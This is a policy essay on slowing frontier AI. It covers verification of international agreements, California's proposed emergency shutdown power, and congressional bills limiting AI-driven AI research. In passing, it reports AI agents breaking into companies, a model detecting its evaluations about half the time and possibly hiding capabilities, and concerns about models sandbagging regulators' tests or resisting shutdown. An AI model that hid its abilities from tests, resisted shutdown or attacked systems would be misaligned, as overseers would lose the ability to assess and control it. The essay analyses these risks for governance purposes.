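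Rivalry grew during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese users can rent remotely. At the summit, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be near the limit of what the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

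Both men describe the relationship as it is now. The experience after Chernobyl suggests that such a channel is still worth having, because governments accepted a duty to warn one another eight years before they agreed on any convention about reactor safety. AI may leave them less time between the two steps. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

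### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have tried before to control a powerful technology while one country led. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines onwards, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Neither government would take the first risk, and the Soviet government had little reason to accept inspections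 that would have preserved the American lead until the plan's last stage. China could likewise object that an AI agreement with permanent chip controls would preserve the American lead.

### What inspectors would have to check

Good verification can partly replace trust. Suppose that in the original game, where racing alone is worth 4 and nobody is afraid, both companies have agreed to slow down and one considers cheating. If inspectors catch it early, the other company starts racing too and the cheat gets only 1. With a probability *d* of being caught, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, or 4 − 3*d*. That is less than the 3 from honest cooperation if *d* is above one third. If the prize for racing alone grows to 10, *d* must be above seven ninths, or about 78%. Inspections that are good enough to deter cheating today may therefore not deter it when AI is near human level.

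*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI, is the most ambitious list of what such a system would need, with about 400 research questions. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Eventually, they want governments to use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. They argue that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should also want the switch, because its monitoring would help against terrorism and instability between countries. They admit that it would be difficult to build and is not a complete strategy. The switch closely resembles what the July signatories asked for, although many of them would not share MIRI's wish to use it.

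Chips are the easiest part of a joint slowdown to check. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and count it again in a data centre. Countries would have to let inspectors into their factories, including the Chinese ones where companies are trying to make replacements for American chips. They would also have to track who uses each chip, since a company can rent computing power in another country without importing any hardware.

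Training runs are harder to check but still leave physical traces. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, would occupy 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for just over three months at 40% of their top speed. It would also need tens of megawatts of electricity. A secret project starting from nothing would struggle to hide that. But a company that openly owned a million such chips could divert 5% of them and finish the same run in about two months, and inspectors who only counted chips and read electricity meters would notice nothing.

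Rivals that agreed to slow down would need to know what each other's chips were computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they hold in memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, so that if a cheat defeated one, another might still catch them. Some rely on security features inside chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. If engineers need several years to finish it, they would have to start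 well before governments are ready to sign an agreement.

AI research inside a company is the hardest activity to check, and near human level it is also the most important. A thousand AI agents looking for a better training method may use the same chips, in much the same way, as a thousand agents writing software for customers. Their research may produce an idea that fits on a page, which the company can use later or pass to a partner. Better algorithms also let a developer get more from the computing power an agreement allows, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs would restrict less over time.

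Outsiders can learn something about this research if they work inside the company. METR did so at Anthropic in the autumn, but the company's redactions made the results harder for rivals to check. An agreement between rivals would need inspectors who could see a company's secrets and report only whether it had kept its promises. If the agreement were between the United States and China, both governments would also have to trust the inspectors not to spy.

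Rules can be written so that inspectors can check them more easily. With a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days, inspectors would need to establish only when the company finished a model and when that model first worked on its successor, and they could get both dates from secure access logs. A limit on the share of research that AI "leads" would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge whether AI led each of thousands of tasks.

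## California's emergency shutdown power, vetoed in 2024 and proposed again in 2026

A government that cannot reach an agreement with its rivals can still regulate the companies on its own territory. California has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to a count by the governor's office cited in the San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The state is also a useful test of whether leverage rises as AI improves, because the same governor has dealt with nearly the same policy twice. In 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In November 2026, his administration proposed giving the state the power to order a shutdown.

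### The bill of 2024

Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported in August 2024 that no existing model had reached the bill's threshold.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry.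 Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers could also have been liable for harm, but only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). The bill gave the state no power to shut down a model itself, so if a company refused to stop a dangerous one, the attorney general would have had to ask a judge to order it.

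Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was a leading opponent. Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes critics' fears that the bill would stifle innovation and crush the open-source community, whose developers let anyone download their models.

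Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) gives two of his reasons. He thought the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous". The first reason supports a narrower law and the second a broader one, but both follow from his view that a model's size is a poor measure of its risk. The break-ins of 2026 count against the second reason, since they involved the leading developers' models. He also wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but that any California law had to rest on empirical evidence.

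### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, for that evidence. In its June 2025 report, the group warned that the opportunity to govern AI effectively "may not remain open indefinitely". Wiener used the group's work to write Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on dangerous releases and no special liability rules.

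Legislators narrowed the bill further to satisfy opponents. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI still lobbied against the bill, saying they preferred federal rules, while Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks".

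In 2026 the risks became less hypothetical, and SB 53 turned out to have a serious gap. Developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it under the law.

### The September order and the November report

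On 18 September 2026, two months after that attack and a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became national news, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new laws by 16 November. He wanted proposals for outside evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks of their safety plans, a "kill switch" and wider incident reporting. Newsom asked only for advice on how to require a kill switch, though Business Today's *Panic button* treated the order as though it already required one.

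The order also told agencies to speed up two laws Newsom had just signed. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In June, McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had described the standards under SB 813 as voluntary, according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

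The agencies' 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends making such standards compulsory. The governor's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state should set the baseline and independent testing should continue through training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies how law can govern AI. The report is not law, so the state will not have the new powers unless legislators grant them.

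### How a shutdown order would work

The developer would have to act first. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that companies would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that state officials would step in only if an AI system posed an imminent danger that its developer could not or would not contain.

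To order a shutdown, officials would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of an AI model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* calls this evidence "compelling". Legislators will have to choose this word carefully, because a weaker standard such as "credible" would let officials act sooner. Suppose a two-day shutdown costs a company and its customers $200 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, the level at which SB 53 calls a loss catastrophic. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of that damage is above 20%, far less certainty than most people would call compelling.

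The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the judge for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If test agents were attacking other companies, for instance, the state might cut off the agents' internet access and leave the developer's public chatbot running. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and revise its safety guidance.

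The report acknowledges that a model already running on servers outside the developer's control would be hard to disable. The shutdown power would therefore work best against companies that keep their models on computers they control, and would do little about a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded.

The shutdown power also depends on somebody noticing the danger. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack, which was too late for a shutdown order to prevent it. Better monitoring and earlier reports might have done more. The November recommendations would cut the ordinary deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident. If the deadline had run from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 22 July instead of 4 August. The public already knew by 21 July, but the rule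 would matter for the many losses of control that OpenAI allegedly never announced.

### Auditors and a cap on automated research

The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or lacked technical skill. CalMatters also lists an option for officials to assign auditors to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR charges no fees, so at least some of that pressure must come from needing access. Under the report's plan, auditors would also give regulators unredacted findings, so officials could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment in November.

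Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. An inspector could check that figure against computer records of which jobs were run, though the company would still have some freedom to decide which jobs to call research.

The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, but would not use it at first. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Officials would wait until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaigners want a cap now because they think the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act, which is also Grace's argument for an early pause. The standby power resembles a company's conditional commitment, but has the advantage that the state, which has no product to lose, would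 decide whether the threshold had been reached.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | None | Developer must be able to do it, and the state can order it |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Continuous, by licensed auditors |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
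| Limit on AI-driven research | None | None | Standby power to cap it |

### What changed in two years

The governor's position changed more than the main safety measures did. The bill he rejected already included outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. But by September 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, and the chief executive of Anthropic was asking for a slowdown. SB 53, a state AI law, had operated without driving the industry away, and two other laws had begun to create a profession of auditors.

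This supports the claim that regulation becomes politically easier as AI advances, but Newsom's change of position is weaker evidence than it appears. He leaves office in January and is a likely candidate for president in 2028, so he gains attention from proposing strict rules that someone else will have to carry out. Recommending a law is also easier than signing one while the companies it restricts are threatening to leave. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, OpenAI would have needed an outside auditor in 2026, who might have noticed that the company's monitoring software was not running on its hacking tests.

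### Whether the legislature will act in time

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days. Otherwise, he warned, it would come "five, six months later", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The legislative calendar made that difficult, because the old legislature's session ended on 30 November and all its pending bills died. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes the legislative expert Chris Micheli, who expected the new members to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then leave until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor.

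At the start of December there were drafts but no pending bills. Newsom said four lawmakers had written bills based on the report. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, notes that Newsom did not name them, but that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pacing of AI development and McNerney one on safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom also planned to order agencies in the second week of December to start the administrative work before any of the bills passed.

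Becerra has become more definite since the summer. When CalMatters asked in September whether he would carry out Newsom's recommendations, his campaign promised "firm guardrails" without answering (*Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines*, 2026). In November, after winning the election, he called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That list leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement, and he has not said whether he will call a special session.

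An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely before that date. If they are right, a shutdown power passed by a simple majority could take effect after the period it was meant for.

### Objections

Some of the rules could face a First Amendment challenge. American courts have treated computer code as speech, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. But courts also distinguish what code expresses from what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. An order to stop agents from attacking a power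 company similarly targets what the software does. A duty to report incidents or computing use is safer than the social media rule, since companies would be reporting facts rather than opinions about controversial speech.

A more practical worry is that officials could shut down a model that hospitals and businesses may rely on before a judge has heard the company. The law has long allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. A successful suit could repay a cold-storage company for its poultry, but an AI developer might lose customers permanently. A bill could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a hearing within a day or two and making each order expire unless a judge renewed it.

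California may also lack people who can judge whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe. Its emergency office is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and even the federal centre for AI standards has had trouble hiring. Licensed auditors would supply some of the expertise, but few organisations can do these audits yet. The federal government has intelligence agencies and national authority, so it would be a more natural holder of the power. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a July proposal to give it to the Department of Homeland Security. Until Congress passes that bill, an imperfect state power is better than none, provided officials use it only in the rare cases the report describes. Steve Hilton, the Republican who lost to Becerra, called the kill switch "a gimmick"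 and warned against rushing into bad regulation during a panic. His criticism applies less to the audits and reports than to the switch, because they would also be useful when there is no emergency.

Large companies might also capture the system, since they can afford audits, employ former regulators and lobby over the standards. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened SB 53 after the industry lobbied them. People also move between advising the state and working for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the 2025 expert group with Li and Jennifer Chayes, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the new report on the company's behalf. State-assigned auditors would remove one way for companies to influence their inspectors, and a high revenue threshold would spare small competitors the cost.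 Neither measure would stop a later legislature from weakening the standards once public attention had faded.

### New York, Illinois and the federal attempts to override the states

New York and Illinois have laws similar to SB 53, under which large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires those reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act's history is similar to that of California's law. The legislature first passed a version that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the governor negotiated the ban away. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. In September 2026 the lawmakers who wrote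 the three states' laws asked AI companies to negotiate their own pacing agreement, with outside verification. In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Andrew Gounardes, they admit that AI's progress "is likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

Congress could override all these laws by passing a federal one. In 2025 Republicans tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal state laws, although MeriTalk describes the order as overriding them.

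A June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In exchange, developers would face federal transparency rules and outside audits. OpenAI published its own plan the same month, which would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI had lobbied against the California law a year earlier, so the plan suggests that it now prefers fixed, known duties to whatever the states might add next. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the November election.

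A three-year bar starting in mid-2027 would last until mid-2030, which covers the whole near-human-level period on the faster forecasts. If the accompanying federal rules were weak, no state could strengthen them during that time. The election made such a bargain harder to pass, because Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes. Wiener, who won a seat in the House, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. A strict California law would help him even if Congress eventually replaced it, because companies would accept tougher federal rules in exchange for ending the state law.

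## Bills in Congress to limit AI that builds AI

A federal law could cover every American frontier developer. Most AI bills in Congress deal with testing, reporting or liability, and a company that obeyed them could still develop AI as fast as it liked. Three types of law would slow AI research itself: a ban on systems above a certain level of ability, a required wait before a new model can help build its successor, and a limit on the computing power a company uses for research. By December 2026, only the ban had been introduced as a bill.

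### Bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to send the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one.

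Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an article hostile to the bill, reports that the pause would cover every system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that a forbidden run needs, but about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish the smallest such run in just over three months, and a cluster that small is fairly easy to hide. A developer could also make progress without breaking the rule, by improving its algorithms until a smaller run gave the same results or by using existing models for research without changing them. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

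The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary that defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This sets the threshold at human level, well below the usual meaning of the word. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. The ban could cover models already on sale if meeting any one of these criteria were enough, but if a system had to meet them all, a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out one capability.

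Officials would have to test for these abilities, and the tests are becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety researchers found OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that they were testing it. A model that detects a test may hide what it can do, so a company could break the ban without knowing it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree limits among themselves based partly on a more objective measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He has not said what the limit should be, and later stages of training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions.

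Under the bill, a court could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties might deter executives, but officials might hesitate to dissolve a trillion-dollar company over a disputed test result. Another weakness is that the pause ends only when the new department is fully staffed and has issued its rules, so a president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause.

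Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored that bill and plans one of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards or activity logs would face criminal penalties. Auditors would need the logs to see which system made a change.

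Khanna has the difficult task of deciding when a model counts as improving itself. A company could have a person approve every change its AI agents propose, then argue that people are making the improvements. If the agents proposed thousands of changes a day, that approval would mean little. But if the law counted any help from AI as self-improvement, it would outlaw the way companies already write software. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own systems.

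### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's proposal of 30 November avoids this problem by regulating when a new model may start work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor, so that people can study the new model first. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a largely critical account. He also wants the law to require evaluators inside the companies and risk assessments before frontier training runs, in addition to the compulsory outside tests he had already called for.

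An invented example shows how the wait could slow development. Suppose a company uses each generation of its models to build the next, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The first four generations take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months to build, or 11.25 months in all. If the pattern continued, the company could build any number of further generations before the end of the twelfth month. If the company had to wait 2.5 months after each generation, and nobody built anything during the wait, the fourth generation would arrive after 18.75 months. Each later generation would arrive at least 2.5 months after the one before it, however capable the models became.

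In practice the company would keep building with its older models during each wait. If work on the next generation continues at the speed of the newest model the company is allowed to use, the second generation takes 4.25 months, the third 2.75 and the fourth 1.5.

| Generation | Finished with no wait | Finished with a wait, nothing built during it | Finished with a wait, older models still building |
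|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 11.5 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 18.75 | 14.5 |

The waits now delay the fourth generation by only 3.25 months instead of 7.5. The 2.5-month minimum gap also disappears, because the second generation can build the fourth before the company may use the third. A waiting period therefore slows a runaway acceleration much less than it first appears to, unless the law also limits what older models may do.

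Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the proposal would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The example supports his objection, because even if nobody builds during the waits, the last two generations arrive 3.25 months apart, compared with six months for the first.

A longer wait would have a larger effect. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed, as one of several options, that only models at least nine months old should do AI research. In the example, a nine-month wait during which older models keep building AI delays the fourth generation to 19.5 months. The proposal points out that such a rule has its largest effect if AI research speeds up quickly. People who doubt that it will speed up should therefore expect the rule to burden them little.

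Inspectors could use access logs to check whether a company had waited, as they could under an agreement between companies. But the logs would miss some evasions. A company could train an old model on a new one's answers and then use the old model for the research. It could also train one model continuously and claim that the model was never finished. Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety work, and a similar exemption in law would encourage companies to label ordinary research as safety research, since a more reliable model is often more useful.

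### A limit on computing power for research

Under the AI Futures Project's compute limit, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group would start the limit no later than the point at which AI fully automates programming, which its members' central forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

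Auditors with employee-level access would check how the company used its chips. They would mostly check that the company had published its code and results, so they would not have to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research, which the group thinks a regulator could rarely do well. A company that hid capability research in its 25% would be funding work that it then had to share with competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make it less relevant to their newest models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

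The customer share is easier to abuse. A company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The company could also train its models on its customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests that regulators use to adjust the limits, so auditors would have to look for that as well.

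The remaining 5% would still let the largest companies complete big training runs, and because the limit is a share of their computing power, they could use more for research as they buy more chips. If a company now uses half its computing power for research, a 5% limit would cut that amount by 90%. But if its total computing power triples every year, 5% of the total will match the amount it used before the limit in just over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share to prevent this.

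Some evidence suggests that restricting computing power would slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown at a steady rate, alongside the computing power used to train it. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. But the model assumes that software alone cannot set off a runaway acceleration, which is what the compute limit is meant to prevent. If better algorithms can drive progress without more chips, the limit will slow AI less than the model predicts.

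Moving resources also appeals to some people who are less convinced of the danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They would still prepare to steer companies away from the riskiest research and towards spreading the benefits of existing AI if automated research passed a threshold of severe risk.

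### Bills with Republican support

The bills with Republican sponsors would mostly measure AI research or provide for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use is important because companies use models for research before releasing them to the public. But if danger grows gradually, as Painter feared when Anthropic revised its policy, it might never look imminent.

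Trahan is rewriting the act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would not limit the pace of that work. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

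Two different proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of theirs on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad safety law, but an outline has no statutory wording for companies to follow. Senator Mark Warner's version would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing models.

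| Proposal | Effect on automated AI research | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stops large training runs, then bans the most capable systems | Introduced, no hearing or vote |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Bans self-improvement until an agency approves it | Planned |
| Amodei's waiting period | Delays a new model's use in research | Outline in an essay |
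| AI Futures Project's compute limit | Leaves about 5% of computing power for it | Research group's proposal |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Requires disclosure and audits, with an emergency power to stop it | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Measures it | Introduced in August |

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, sponsor the monitoring act. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, federal evaluators could ask companies how much research AI does without human review, but companies could refuse to take part. It is the mildest of these bills, but any limit on automated research would need the figures that evaluators could request under it.

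### Whether limits would favour large companies or China

Critics suspect that Amodei wants rules that only rich companies can afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation when Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says incumbents would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.

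The strength of the objection depends on the design. If a legal wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's rule does, it would mainly hold back the leader. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of a leader's advantage while a follower used its own new model immediately. The compute limit could instead hold back new companies. A new company with few customers could not use 70% of its chips to serve them, so it would have to leave many idle unless the law exempted small developers.

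Le Pogam's worry about regulators is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside experts estimate each company's risk and cap it, but admits that a government could use such estimates to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power makes it harder for officials to play favourites. The group's sample cap, a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month, is also very loose, since three companies at that limit would together run a risk of about 42% over 18 months.

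The China objection has more support in Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In the invented example, the strict waiting period causes a delay of 7.5 months, which could erase the lead if Chinese developers kept their present speed.

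Chinese developers might not be able to catch up if American AI development slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. One way they follow it is through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Chinese developers are also short of chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the head of DeepSeek said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely.

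These estimates rest on little evidence about how much distillation helps, and they describe a period in which people still direct most research. Once AI accelerates its own development, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now, and losing it would matter more. The reply to the China objection is therefore adequate for a slowdown of a few months with strict chip controls and better security against theft, but much weaker for the Sanders-Casar pause, which has no fixed end.

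### The election and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Counts differ because some races took longer to settle. An early NBC projection gave Democrats 54 senators, with two seats uncalled. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the result at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, where the Democratic total was nine more than Wiblin's minimum.

If all Democrats agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. For that, Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators but, on the December count, 31 Republican representatives rather than 40.

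According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is compatible with Wiblin's lower ranking of AI among voters' concerns, because voters can have several major reasons and the poll combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, though mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The 67% of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly have not said whether they want a ban, a wait or something else.

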